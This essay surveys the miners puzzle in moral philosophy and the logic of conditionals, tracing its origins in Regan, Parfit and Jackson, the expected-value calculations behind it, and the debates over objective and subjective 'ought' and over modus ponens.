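# The Miners Puzzle and What We Ought to Do Under Uncertainty

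## The mine-shaft case and where it came from

The miners puzzle is a thought experiment about acting on incomplete information. Moral philosophers use it to ask whether what a person ought to do depends on the facts or on her evidence about them. Logicians and philosophers of language use it to test theories of the words "if" and "ought". Its best-known form comes from *Ifs and Oughts*, by the Berkeley philosophers Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010).

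Flood water is about to pour into a mine. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all the water goes down the other one and everyone lives. If they block the empty shaft, all the water goes down the miners' shaft and everyone drowns. If they block neither, each shaft fills halfway, and only the miner lowest down drowns.

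| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 live | 0 live |
| Block shaft B | 0 live | 10 live |
| Block neither | 9 live | 9 live |

Nearly everyone thinks the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this verdict is largely independent of moral theory. They expect people who count only consequences to accept it, along with most people whose ethics rests on duties or virtues, though some extreme view might reject it.

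If the miners are in A, blocking A would save one more life than blocking neither shaft, and the same is true of B. The miners must be in one or the other, so the rescuers know for certain, before they act, that there is a better choice than blocking neither. Oddly, they still seem right not to try for it.

### The objective and the subjective ought

Philosophers usually describe this oddity by distinguishing two senses of "ought". The objective "ought" depends on all the facts, including those the agent doesn't know. As a rough test, Kolodny and MacFarlane suggest imagining what an omniscient being would advise. The subjective "ought" depends on what the agent has reason to believe when she acts. The rescuers objectively ought to block whichever shaft holds the miners, but subjectively they ought to leave both open.

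Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who first put miners into the story, illustrated the distinction between subjective and objective rightness in an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988). In his example, someone has every reason to believe that her act will save a life, but it kills someone. Her act is subjectively right but objectively wrong. Parfit added that calling an act objectively wrong does not imply blame. On a utilitarian view, Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly when they had him. This means only that having him would have been wrong if they had known what would follow, which they could not have known.

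The words "reason to believe" exclude beliefs held without evidence. If a rescuer feels sure, on no evidence, that the miners are in A, it does not follow that she subjectively ought to block A. Parfit's reason was that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify acts. Authors use "subjective" differently. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, reserves it for views that go by the agent's actual beliefs, and uses "prospective" for what it would be rational to choose given the limits on what the agent can know.

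### Expected value and the odds

The usual way to make the rescuers' verdict precise is to compare expected values. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. In Parfit's example, an act has a 1/2 chance of saving twenty people and a 1/5 chance of causing five deaths, so its expected value is 20/2 − 5/5, or 9 lives.

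Suppose the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, and saving ten lives is worth exactly ten times as much as saving one. Blocking A then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 lives, and so does blocking B. Blocking neither saves nine miners whichever shaft they are in, so its expected value is 9.

Parfit considered a rule that requires none of this arithmetic: when the rescuers cannot find out what is objectively right, they should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. He called this rule too simple, and the miners case shows why. At even odds, blocking A and blocking B each have a 50 percent chance of being the best choice, while blocking neither has no chance. The rule therefore requires the rescuers to gamble on a shaft.

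The rule can still fail when the odds are uneven. If the miners are 60 percent likely to be in A, its followers will block A and save an expected 6 lives, when leaving both shafts open would save 9 for certain. The rule also fails if the safe option saves more lives, as long as it falls short of saving everyone. Suppose there are a thousand miners, and 999 are sure to survive if both shafts stay open. Leaving them open is still certain not to be best, so a follower of the rule would block one shaft and risk all thousand lives for a chance to save one more.

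In Richard Chappell's blog post *Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2010), a demon offers a woman named Sally three buttons. One of the first two will free ten prisoners and the other will free none, while the third is sure to free nine. Chappell asks whether one would want the demon to pick a gambler or someone who plays it safe the next time it plays. Over a hundred rounds, with ten new prisoners each time, a guesser would free about 500 people and someone who always pressed the third button would free 900. The guesser would do the objectively best thing in about fifty of those rounds, and the other player would do it in none.

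How far does the case for safety reach? Let p be the probability that the miners are in A, and let s be the number of miners, out of ten, who survive if the rescuers take the safe option. ("Safe" here means only that the result is the same wherever the miners are. Somebody still dies.) Blocking A has an expected value of 10p, blocking B has 10(1 − p), and the safe option has s. The safe option is therefore best when

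s > 10p and s > 10(1 − p),

which amounts to saying that p lies between 1 − s/10 and s/10.

In the original case, leaving both shafts open saves nine of the ten miners (s = 9), and the rescuers should do so if the probability p that the miners are in A is between 0.1 and 0.9. Even if they are 85 percent confident that the miners are in A, they should leave both shafts open, because blocking A would save an expected 8.5 lives, which is less than 9. Past 90 percent they should block A. With s = 7 the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7. With s = 5 the range is empty, because at least one shaft always has an even or better chance of holding the miners, so blocking it saves at least 5 expected lives. If leaving both open would save only four, then at even odds the rescuers should block either shaft, for an expected 5 lives against 4. Leaving both shafts open is the better choice in the original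 case because it loses only one miner in ten.

The verdict depends much more on expected value when s is 4 than when s is 9. Under a different rule, maximin, one chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Someone who follows maximin will leave both shafts open whenever doing so saves anyone, so she agrees with the calculation above when s is 9 and disagrees when s is 4. Mason allows that maximin may sometimes be the more morally appropriate strategy, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The standard case cannot settle whether to use maximin or expected value, because its numbers are so lopsided that quite different attitudes to risk lead to the same choice.

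### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Changing s from 9 to 4 reverses the expected-value verdict, but saving ten is still the best outcome, saving some the next best, and saving none the worst. The rescuers also still objectively ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if they are in B. So somebody who knew the odds and everything the rescuers objectively ought to do in each situation still could not work out what the rescuers ought to do when they don't know where the miners are.

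The American philosopher Allan Gibbard made this point in general terms in a 2005 article that Kolodny and MacFarlane quote. Gibbard wrote that objective oughts yield "only an ordinal utility scale for the sure alternatives". An ordinal scale only ranks the outcomes. What one subjectively ought to do also depends on cardinal utilities, which measure how much better or worse each outcome is than the next.

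Kolodny and MacFarlane illustrate the point with a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, and if none is, the best thing to do in light of all the facts is to speed through. Yet she plainly should not speed through. If the possible car were instead a possible mud puddle, with the same probabilities and the same ranking, what she ought to do would change.

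Suppose, for example, that a clear run at speed is worth 10, stopping first is worth 9, hitting a puddle at speed is worth 5, and a collision is worth −9,990. In both stories the clear run ranks first, stopping second and the hazard last. If the chance of the hazard is one in a hundred, speeding has an expected value of 9.95 when the hazard is a puddle and −90 when it is a car. Stopping is worth 9 either way, so the driver should speed if the hazard is a puddle and stop first if it is a car. Speeding has the higher expected value as long as the chance of a puddle is below one in five, but the chance of a car would have to be below one in ten thousand.

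The size of the benefit matters as well. Mason opens with a similar junction, at night, where the driver hopes to get home in time to send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save a lot of people a lot of money. The more the email is worth, the greater the risk of a crash that an expected-value calculation can justify. Many people will find this uncomfortable, but it follows directly from taking the size of benefits and harms into account.

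### Regan's footnote, Parfit's miners and Jackson's drugs

Philosophers often credit the miners case to Donald Regan, which is partly right. Kolodny and MacFarlane say that they took the example from Parfit, who credited a footnote in Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). That footnote, on pages 264 and 265, has the same structure and numbers as the later case, but no miners, shafts or water.

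The example involves Whiff and Poof, two characters who recur throughout Regan's book. Each can push a button or leave it alone, and the results depend on the combination of their choices. In this version Whiff can also choose "override", which makes Poof's choice irrelevant.

| Whiff's choice | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 10 | 0 |
| Not push | 0 | 10 |
| Override | 9 | 9 |

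The figures are units of value, and Regan gives no story to explain them. Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not to push, so pushing and not pushing each have an expected value of 5, while overriding guarantees 9. An act utilitarian holds that each person should do the act with the best consequences. Regan concluded that an act utilitarian who goes by her own probabilities ought to override, even though there is a better act whether Poof pushes or not.

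Regan used this example only to answer a possible objection. His book proposes a new theory, co-operative utilitarianism, on which each person should work out who else is available to co-operate and then do her part in the best joint plan. His practical advice for applying the theory sometimes leads people to give up on the best result theoretically possible, and a reader might object to this. In the footnote, Regan replies that a sensible person applying any consequentialist theory will sometimes do the same.

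The miners case first appears in Parfit's draft of 29 March 1988, which cites page 265 of Regan's book, so Andrić credits the case to Parfit in *The Case of the Miners* (2013). In the draft, rescuers must choose which of three floodgates to close before they can find out where the men are. Closing Gate 1 saves ten if the men are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing Gate 2 does the reverse. Closing Gate 3 saves nine for certain. Parfit kept all of Regan's numbers but changed what the agent doesn't know. In Regan's case, Whiff has to guess what another person, Poof, will decide, which raises the question of whether Poof is guessing too. The miners' location is already fixed and doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning.

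Parfit used the case, which came from Regan's footnotes, to show that people deciding what to do should aim at subjective rightness. On this view, objective rightness is a moral theory's ideal but has little practical importance. The draft then uses that conclusion to defend act consequentialism against Regan's main argument. Regan had objected that the theory can count two people as each acting rightly even when together they have missed the best outcome. Suppose that you and I must each choose A or B. The best result comes if we both choose B, the second best if we both choose A, and a bad one if we differ. If we both choose A, each of us has done the best thing possible given what the other did. Parfit answered that this objection concerns objective rightness, which should not guide anyone's choice. Two people who think about what each has reason to expect will see that B is the obvious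 option to coordinate on, and will both choose it.

A larger rescue appears in Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (Kiesewetter 2012) reports that the rescuers in this version can either take a 50 percent chance of saving all 100 miners or save 90 for certain. The proportions are the same as before, so the certain option still has the higher expected value, 90 lives against 50. By this time Parfit had new names for the senses of "ought": fact-relative for the objective one, evidence-relative for what this terminology calls subjective, and belief-relative for one that depends on the agent's beliefs. Parfit also had a more exact target, using the 100 miners to reject the claim that people ought to try to do what would be right in the fact-relative sense.

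The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson published the other famous case of this kind in 1991, between Parfit's two versions. His article defended consequentialism against the objection that it leaves too little room for special concern for family and friends. In the case, Jill, a physician, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson thought it clear that she should prescribe drug A, though she knows that one of the others would be better.

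Jackson's case closely resembles the miners case, but two differences affect the calculation. Drug A is only very likely to work, so it is not a perfectly safe option as defined above. The stakes are also far more uneven. If John's death counts as 0 and a complete cure as 10, mere relief from a minor skin complaint must be very close to 10. If relief counts as 9.99 and we ignore the small chance that drug A fails, Jill would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure which drug was the cure before she should prescribe it, while the rescuers need to be only 90 percent sure.

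Jackson argued that an ethical theory needs what he called "a story from the inside of an agent", because the fact that an act would have the best results can't guide someone who has no access to that fact. Fred Feldman had discussed an example with the same structure in 1986, but concluded that the right act is the one that would actually turn out best.

Kolodny and MacFarlane replaced the floodgates in Parfit's case of the ten miners with sandbags, which made doing nothing the safe option. Whiff must override and Parfit's rescuers must close a third gate, but these rescuers can leave the sandbags unused. If they block the wrong shaft, they drown nine people who would have lived without their help, which is a reason to hold back even for someone who has no interest in expected values. Kolodny and MacFarlane also used the case in a new way, as the setting for a short argument by cases that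 seems to prove that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts.

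## The adviser who knows where the miners are

To answer that argument, we need to know whose information the word "ought" depends on. Kolodny and MacFarlane test the possible answers by adding an adviser to the story. The rescuer concludes that she ought to leave both shafts open, since nine miners will then survive. The adviser, who knows that the miners are in shaft A, tells her, "No, you ought to block shaft A," because this will save all ten.

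The rescuer has reasoned well from what she knows. The adviser also seems right, and his "No" sounds like real disagreement with her. It is surprisingly hard to find a meaning for "ought" that fits all of this.

In Kolodny and MacFarlane's other dialogue, the adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but he understands the water better than the rescuer does. He can see that it will hit shaft A harder. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water into A will collapse a clay wall and seal the shaft, so B will flood. If the rescuers sandbag A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will go down each shaft. If they sandbag B, all the water will go down A.

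| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 9 live | 9 live |
| Block shaft B | 0 live | 10 live |
| Block neither | 10 live | 0 live |

The rescuer again says that she ought to block neither shaft, which she thinks will guarantee nine survivors. The hydrologist replies that she ought to block shaft A, because that will guarantee nine. Given what he knows, and at even odds, blocking A saves nine and each alternative saves an expected five. His "ought" is neither the objective one nor her subjective one. Someone who knew everything would never tell her to block A, but would tell her to leave both shafts open if the miners are in A and to block B if they are in B. The rescuer knows nothing about the clay wall, so her evidence still favours leaving both shafts open.

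### Objectivism and the lesser wrong

Objectivists can easily say that the adviser who knows where the miners are is right and the rescuer is wrong, but they also have to explain how she should decide before he arrives. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who defended objectivism in his *Ethics* (1912), held that we may be justified in saying something we don't know to be true if it is very probably true. For the rescuer, this amounts to the rule that Parfit called too simple, and as Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, it can't justify leaving both shafts open.

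Kiesewetter (2011) argues in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* that objectivism is worse than unhelpful. Most philosophers agree that it is irrational not to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. In Jackson's drug case, an objectivist doctor believes that she ought not to prescribe the safe drug. If she is rational, she will therefore intend not to prescribe it, and will instead take a 50 percent risk of killing her patient for a 50 percent chance of curing his skin.

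Peter Graham, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a defence of objectivism in 2010 that directly addresses this kind of objection. Chappell (2021), in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, describes Graham as holding that a conscientious person will choose a safe option that is slightly wrong rather than risk doing something much worse. She does so because her concern not to act wrongly varies in strength with how wrong each option is, as Graham explains in his chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness*.

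Suppose we measure an act's wrongness by how many more people die than if the rescuers had done the best thing available. Leaving both shafts open then has a certain wrongness of 1. Blocking one shaft has an even chance of a wrongness of 0 or 10, so its expected wrongness is 5. On this measure, the act with the least expected wrongness always has the highest expected value. Graham therefore gets the right answer about the rescuers, but it becomes hard to see how his view differs from the view that they ought to maximise expected value. Michael Zimmerman, who holds a view of that kind, has argued that the difference is only terminological.

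Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021) also defends the separation of wrongness from blame. In one example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet. Somebody has wired the switch to a bomb, which Chen has no way of knowing, and twenty people die. An objectivist will say that Chen acted wrongly but blamelessly, like someone who takes an identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Graham answers the complaint that objectivism cannot guide people who lack the facts by comparing it to hedonism, the view that how well off you are depends only on your pleasures and pains. Hedonism makes no reference to evidence, yet a selfish person can use it to value the possible outcomes of a choice and then apply a decision theory to those values. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person can't do the same with an objective moral theory.

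The miners case gives less support to the idea of blameless wrongdoing than Chen's does. Andrić imagines that the rescuers block shaft A and then discover that the miners were there. He thinks the rescuers should still judge that they took too great a risk and acted wrongly, and that bystanders should blame them, even though all ten miners are alive. Oedipus, by contrast, concludes that his acts were wrong all along, however good his evidence was, once he learns whom he has killed and married. Andrić therefore claims support for subjectivism only from the miners case, and leaves the tension with Oedipus unresolved.

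Chappell doubts that avoiding wrongdoing is what a conscientious person ultimately cares about. Suppose you will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you have good evidence that you will wrongly help only a little. You then learn that you may lose the power to help, through no fault of your own, in which case doing nothing would be permissible. Someone whose goal was to avoid wrongdoing should welcome this news, but Chappell thinks a conscientious person would be sorry to hear it.

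The hydrologist is a more direct problem for objectivism. He knows that, wherever the miners are, blocking A is not the best choice, so if objectivism is true, he knows his advice to block A is false. Graham argues against subjectivists by pointing out that a fully informed bystander will tell an agent to do what is objectively best. Chappell replies that a bystander who knows only somewhat more than the agent will just as naturally say that she "ought" to do what has the higher expected value on his evidence.

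### Subjectivism and advice that makes itself true

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard defended a subjective view of duty in a 1932 lecture. W. D. Ross had taken the objective view in *The Right and the Good* but, as Zimmerman notes in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, rejected it in his later *Foundations of Ethics*. According to Kiesewetter, Prichard, the later Ross and Jackson all make "ought" depend on what the agent actually believes. Zimmerman (2006) asks whether we are obliged to maximise actual value, to maximise expected value, or to do what we think will maximise actual value. He defends the second view, the only one of the three that supports the rescuers' verdict.

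Subjectivists get the rescuer right but have trouble with her adviser. If "you ought to block shaft A" is a claim about the rescuer's present evidence, it is false, and the adviser presumably knows this. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson remarked that when someone asks her for moral advice, she looks beyond what that person believes and takes it to be "incumbent on me to find out what is the case".

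According to Ross, Prichard replied that the advice itself gives the agent new evidence, so once she hears that the miners are in A, she ought to block A. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the agent and the adviser would then be talking about different bodies of evidence, so they wouldn't disagree. Prichard's reply also works only if she can learn from what the adviser tells her. If she has good reason to think he is ill-informed or malicious, and he knows this, the subjectivist has to say that they both know his advice is false. Yet he will surely believe that she ought to block A, whatever he decides to say.

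Kiesewetter agrees that the advice must already be true when the adviser gives it, unlike "You want to go left at the light", which isn't literally true when you say it to a driver. He proposes that what the rescuer ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, which may differ from her evidence when somebody makes the claim. By the time she acts she will have heard the adviser, so his statement is true when he makes it, and she can admit that her earlier conclusion was mistaken. The hydrologist's advice is also true when he gives it, because once he has explained about the clay wall, blocking A is the best choice on her evidence. Kiesewetter's view fits Andrić's judgment that a rescuer who learns where the miners are before she acts should change her mind about what she ought to do, but one who learns it afterwards need not.

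Kiesewetter discusses Jackson's drug example, but his answers to the obvious objections also apply to the mine. If the adviser is out of earshot, or the rescuer justifiably distrusts him, she ought to leave both shafts open even though he knows that the miners are in A. If her distrust is unjustified, his advice is still true, because she would believe him if she were reasoning properly. An informed bystander who had decided to keep quiet about the miners' location could truly tell her that she ought to leave both shafts open, though Kiesewetter thinks this would be misleading because it suggests that the speaker has no better information to offer.

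A harder question is why anyone should look for more evidence. If what the rescuer ought to do depends on whatever evidence she ends up with, looking further will only change what she ought to do, not help her discover it. Kiesewetter therefore revises the view so that what she ought to do later depends on the evidence she would have by then if she looked for evidence as she ought to in the meantime. Whether she ought to look now depends only on her present evidence, so the definition doesn't lead to an infinite regress.

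The revision doesn't cover an adviser whom she had no reason to seek out. Had he stayed silent, she could still have correctly concluded that she ought to leave both shafts open. Kiesewetter accepts that the adviser, by sharing what he knows, helps her pursue what she cares about, which is saving the miners, but doesn't strictly help her find out what she ought to do. This is a large concession, since advice seemed to be a problem for subjectivists because advisers seem to help people find out what they ought to do.

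### Separate senses of "ought"

Parfit and Chappell think the rescuer and the first adviser can both be right, because she means the subjective "ought" and he means the objective one. Chappell thinks both senses are useful. The objective "ought" picks out the best decision and the subjective "ought" the wisest, and if you depart from the wisest decision, something has gone wrong in you as an agent.

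Kolodny and MacFarlane object that if this were so, the adviser would be wrong to say "No", since he would not be contradicting her. The hydrologist would need a third sense of "ought", and we could easily invent advisers who would need a fourth and a fifth. Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts". Graham and Kiesewetter also insist that someone deciding what to do is asking one question and needs one answer to act on.

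Sepielli, in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, thinks that what you subjectively ought to do is your best try at doing what you have objective reason to do. When Jackson's doctor decides that she subjectively ought to prescribe the safe drug, she has already taken into account that it is certainly not the best drug for her patient. She needs no further "ought" to choose between the subjective and objective ones. This explains well how the rescuer can decide, but it doesn't explain why her adviser says "No".

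Parfit's version has its own difficulty, which Kiesewetter set out in a 2012 article. Parfit held that a claim is normative, in the sense of being about what matters, only if it involves reasons, and that reasons come from the facts, whether or not we know them. So in his case of the hundred miners, the rescuers have decisive reason to choose whichever gamble would save everyone. Yet Parfit thought that when they decide what to do, they should ignore this and save ninety for certain. The "ought" that should guide them then implies no reason to do what it requires, so by Parfit's own standard it isn't normative.

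Parfit sometimes widened the standard to include "apparent reasons", meaning the reasons you would have if your beliefs were true. Kiesewetter replies that such hypothetical reasons don't matter in themselves, since you can ignore the reasons you would have if a stranger's beliefs were true. Besides, the rescuers' beliefs are true but incomplete, so the reasons they would have if their beliefs were true are the reasons they actually have, which count against the safe option. Kiesewetter concludes that decisive reasons must themselves depend on evidence. One can distinguish senses of "ought", and so avoid the dilemma, without adopting Parfit's theory of reasons.

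### Contextualism and relativism

Contextualists think "ought" has a single meaning but, like "here", depends on the context in which someone uses it. In the simplest version, a claim about what someone ought to do concerns the speaker's own evidence. The hydrologist then no longer needs a special sense of the word. But Kolodny and MacFarlane compare the resulting dialogue to one in which a speaker in Miami says that it is warm here and a speaker in Anchorage replies, "No, it isn't warm here."

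A more flexible contextualist can say that the relevant evidence depends on the conversation and includes everything the speakers know between them. Each adviser then contradicts the rescuer and is right. Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, defend a contextualist theory on which subjective and objective uses of "ought" differ in whether information affects how we rank the possibilities. Kolodny and MacFarlane object to flexible contextualism on the grounds that good advice can come from anywhere. Physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft might hear sounds from shaft A and tell the rescuer that she is wrong, though nobody had thought of their evidence as relevant. To allow for such cases, a contextualist has to count the evidence of every possible adviser. The rescuer would then face the same problem as she did under objectivism: she would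 have no good grounds for thinking that she ought to leave both shafts open, because she does not know what most of that evidence is.

On MacFarlane's relativism, the relevant evidence depends on who is assessing the claim. When the rescuer says that she ought to leave both shafts open, her claim is true as assessed by her and false as assessed by either adviser. Once she learns what the adviser knows, she too will assess it as false and take it back. Relativism fits both dialogues and puts no limit on who may give advice. Hindsight is harder for it to explain, since Andrić's rescuers know where the miners were and still don't think that they ought to have blocked that shaft. Kiesewetter reads Kolodny and MacFarlane as allowing that the agent's own evidence can be the relevant evidence when advice is no longer possible, which would solve this problem.

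If relativism is true, no single answer to the rescuer's question is correct for everyone. Kiesewetter objects that there would then be many truths about what one person ought to do at one time, and that person could not act on all of them together. Chappell accepts that we talk roughly as relativists describe, but concludes that "What should I do?" is a badly formed question, because no fixed property makes an answer to it correct. He would rather ask what is best and what is wisest.

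### The new miners puzzle

Even someone who keeps both senses of "ought" may think that the objective one has more authority, and that we fall back on the subjective one only when we don't know what we objectively ought to do. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue that the miners case refutes this too. Their target is a principle they call the Positive Link, which they find in Sepielli: if you know that you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it. Their argument goes like this:

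1. You know that there is one particular shaft, A or B, that you objectively ought to block.
2. Blocking A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking B.
3. If you objectively ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you objectively ought to do the other. (If you ought to go to Paris, you ought to go to France.)
4. So you know that you objectively ought to block a shaft.
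5. By the Positive Link, you subjectively ought to block a shaft.
6. But it isn't true that you subjectively ought to block a shaft, since you ought to leave both open.

The rescuer can't plead ignorance here. She knows that she objectively ought to block one of the shafts, though not which one, and she could easily block one.

Step 3, which philosophers call upward monotonicity, has well-known apparent counterexamples. If you ought to post a letter, it sounds odd to say that you ought to post it or burn it. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but perhaps he ought not to accept, because he would never write it. Muñoz and Spencer think that the principle holds in the miners case even if it sometimes fails elsewhere. They suggest that an omniscient adviser who recommends blocking shaft A would thereby recommend blocking a shaft.

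They therefore give up the Positive Link, and find it hard to repair. One could restrict it to fully specific options, since there are good and bad ways of blocking a shaft. But suppose an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in cave C or cave D, and you don't know which. If your team goes to the wrong cave first, 50 will die, and without snowmobiles another 10 will die on the way down. You know that you objectively ought to send snowmobiles, and you subjectively ought to send them too. But sending snowmobiles isn't a fully specific option, because it leaves open which cave the team goes to first. The restricted principle therefore can't explain why you subjectively ought to send them.

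Muñoz and Spencer think the explanation is that sending snowmobiles saves ten more people whichever cave the team visits first, while blocking a shaft might save nobody. Knowledge of objective value can guide a choice, but knowledge of an objective "ought" can do so only when that "ought" happens to agree with objective value, so they conclude that the objective "ought" has no special authority. They say the same about advice. Their adviser Ada knows that you objectively ought to block a shaft but doesn't know which one, and "Block a shaft!" would plainly be bad advice.

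Chappell rejects step 3. He argues that whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one she would block. If she would block the empty one, everyone would die, so she objectively ought not to block a shaft. Therefore, although she objectively ought to block shaft A, it doesn't follow that she objectively ought to block a shaft, and since she can't tell whether she would pick the right one, she doesn't know that she ought to. A case of Jackson's makes this answer look less natural. It would be wonderful if a malicious man raised both hands, acceptable if he raised neither, and disastrous if he raised only his left. If he raised his left hand, he would raise only that one. On Chappell's view, he ought to raise both hands, but it isn't true that he ought to raise his left.

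Chappell suspects that much of this dispute is about words, but he proposes a test in which you ask an omniscient adviser, "Should I block a shaft?", and the adviser can answer only yes or no. If you would pick the wrong shaft, the adviser should say no. Muñoz and Spencer agree that "yes" would be bad advice from anyone who couldn't go on to name the shaft. They infer that good advice doesn't always match what you objectively ought to do, while Chappell infers that it was never true that you objectively ought to block a shaft.

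## The argument by cases that seems to prove too much

The argument that Kolodny and MacFarlane built on the mine starts from three claims that the rescuers seem entitled to accept:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are in shaft A or they are in shaft B.
4. So either we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

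Three basic rules of logic seem to show that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the verdict that we ought to block neither shaft. Suppose the miners are in A. By modus ponens, which takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", we ought to block A. By disjunction introduction, which lets us weaken "P" to "P or Q", either we ought to block A or we ought to block B. The same two rules lead to the same conclusion if the miners are in B. Since the miners must be in one shaft or the other, disjunction elimination, or reasoning by cases, lets us assert the conclusion outright.

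Giving up disjunction introduction wouldn't help. If we ought to block A, then we ought to block at least one shaft, and the same is true of B, so reasoning by cases still shows that we ought to block at least one shaft. Giving up reasoning by cases wouldn't be enough either, because a shorter argument does without it:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. So it is not the case that we ought to block shaft A.
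3. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
4. So the miners are not in shaft A.

This argument concludes that the miners aren't in A, but ethical reasoning alone can't tell us where they are. The same argument with B in place of A concludes that they aren't in B either. The last step uses modus tollens, the rule that "if P, then Q" and "not Q" give "not P". We can derive this rule from modus ponens by supposing P, inferring Q, and rejecting P because Q contradicts "not Q". Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the only rule this argument shares with the argument by cases is modus ponens, which they reject for indicative conditionals, the ordinary "if" sentences about how things may actually be.

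### Changing the form of the conditionals

A less drastic response is that the conditionals don't have the logical form they seem to have. Perhaps "ought" takes wide scope, governing the whole sentence, so that it means "It ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A." Modus ponens then doesn't let us infer "we ought to block A" from "the miners are in A."

Kolodny and MacFarlane show that the wide-scope reading doesn't avoid the problem. Logicians usually say that something ought to be so if it is true in all the best possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. On the wide-scope reading, we block A in every best world where the miners are in A, and we block B in every best world where they are in B. We know that the miners are in one or the other, so we block a shaft in every best world. It follows that we ought to block a shaft.

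Another option is to treat "if … ought" as a single idiom, meaning that something is true in the best worlds given some condition. This stops both the original argument and the wide-scope version. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if every known language expressed the same idiom by combining its word for "if" with its word for obligation. The idiom also can't handle sentences whose "then" part combines an obligation with a plain prediction, as in an example from the logician Richmond Thomason: if John has promised to stop smoking, then either he ought to stop or he will get out of his promise.

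### How "if" can change what is best

Kolodny and MacFarlane instead explain "if" and "ought" separately, using information states. An information state is the set of worlds that might be actual, given what is known. A simplified version of the puzzle has six worlds, since the miners may be in either shaft and the rescuers may do any of three things.

"We ought to do X" is true, given an information state, if we do X in all the best worlds in that state. To evaluate "if P, then Q", we first remove the worlds where P is false, and then ask whether Q is true given the worlds that remain. The theory doesn't say what makes a world best. A consequentialist may use expected value and a deontologist may use moral principles. With expected lives saved, and even odds at the start, the model looks like this:

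| Information state | Block A | Block B | Block neither | In the best worlds, we |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners in A or B | 5 | 5 | 9 | block neither |
| Miners in A | 10 | 0 | 9 | block A |
| Miners in B | 0 | 10 | 9 | block B |

The top row describes the rescuers' actual information, so they ought to block neither shaft. To evaluate "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we remove the worlds where the miners are in B, which leaves us with the middle row. In the best world there, we block A, so the conditional is true. The conditional about B is true for the same reason.

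Suppose the miners are in fact in A. Then "The miners are in A" is true, whatever anyone knows, and so is "If the miners are in A, we ought to block A." But applying modus ponens to these two truths gives "We ought to block A," which is false because we evaluate it in the top row, using the rescuers' actual information.

Narrowing the information state removes possibilities, and it can also change the ranking of the worlds that remain. The world where the miners are in A and we block neither shaft is one of the best in the top row. It is still available in the middle row, but it is no longer one of the best.

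Conditionals are more complicated when the "if" clause itself contains an "ought", as in "If we ought to block just one shaft, the miners are in A." We can't remove worlds one at a time, because what we ought to do depends on the whole information state. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead find the largest parts of the state in which the "if" clause is true throughout, and require the rest of the sentence to be true in each of them. In the mine there are two such parts, one with the miners in A and one with them in B. The miners aren't in A in the second part, so the conditional isn't true. This is the right result, since the rescuers have no more reason to accept it than its counterpart about B.

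### Where else modus ponens fails, and where it is safe

Few people would give up modus ponens because of the miners case alone, so it matters that similar examples arise without "ought". Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine a murder with two suspects. If the butler did it, it must have happened in the morning. If the nephew did it, it must have happened in the evening. One of them did it, but as long as nobody knows which, neither "it must have happened in the morning" nor "it must have happened in the evening" is true.

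"Should" works the same way when it means what is likely, as in "They should be home by now." Suppose the two suspects, the butler and the nephew, are equally likely to be guilty. If the butler did it, there is a 90 percent chance that the murder happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, there is a 90 percent chance that it happened in the evening. Then if the butler did it, it should have happened in the morning, and if the nephew did it, it should have happened in the evening. But overall, morning and evening are each only 50 percent likely. Carr (2014), in *The If P, Ought P Problem*, makes the general point that we judge "probably" inside a conditional by the speaker's information together with whatever the "if" clause adds.

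Vann McGee published a well-known counterexample in 1985, based on the 1980 American presidential election. Ronald Reagan and John Anderson were both Republicans, and Jimmy Carter was the Democrat. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. A Republican did win. But it was false that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Anderson had almost no chance of beating Carter. A wide-scope reading doesn't even seem to be available here.

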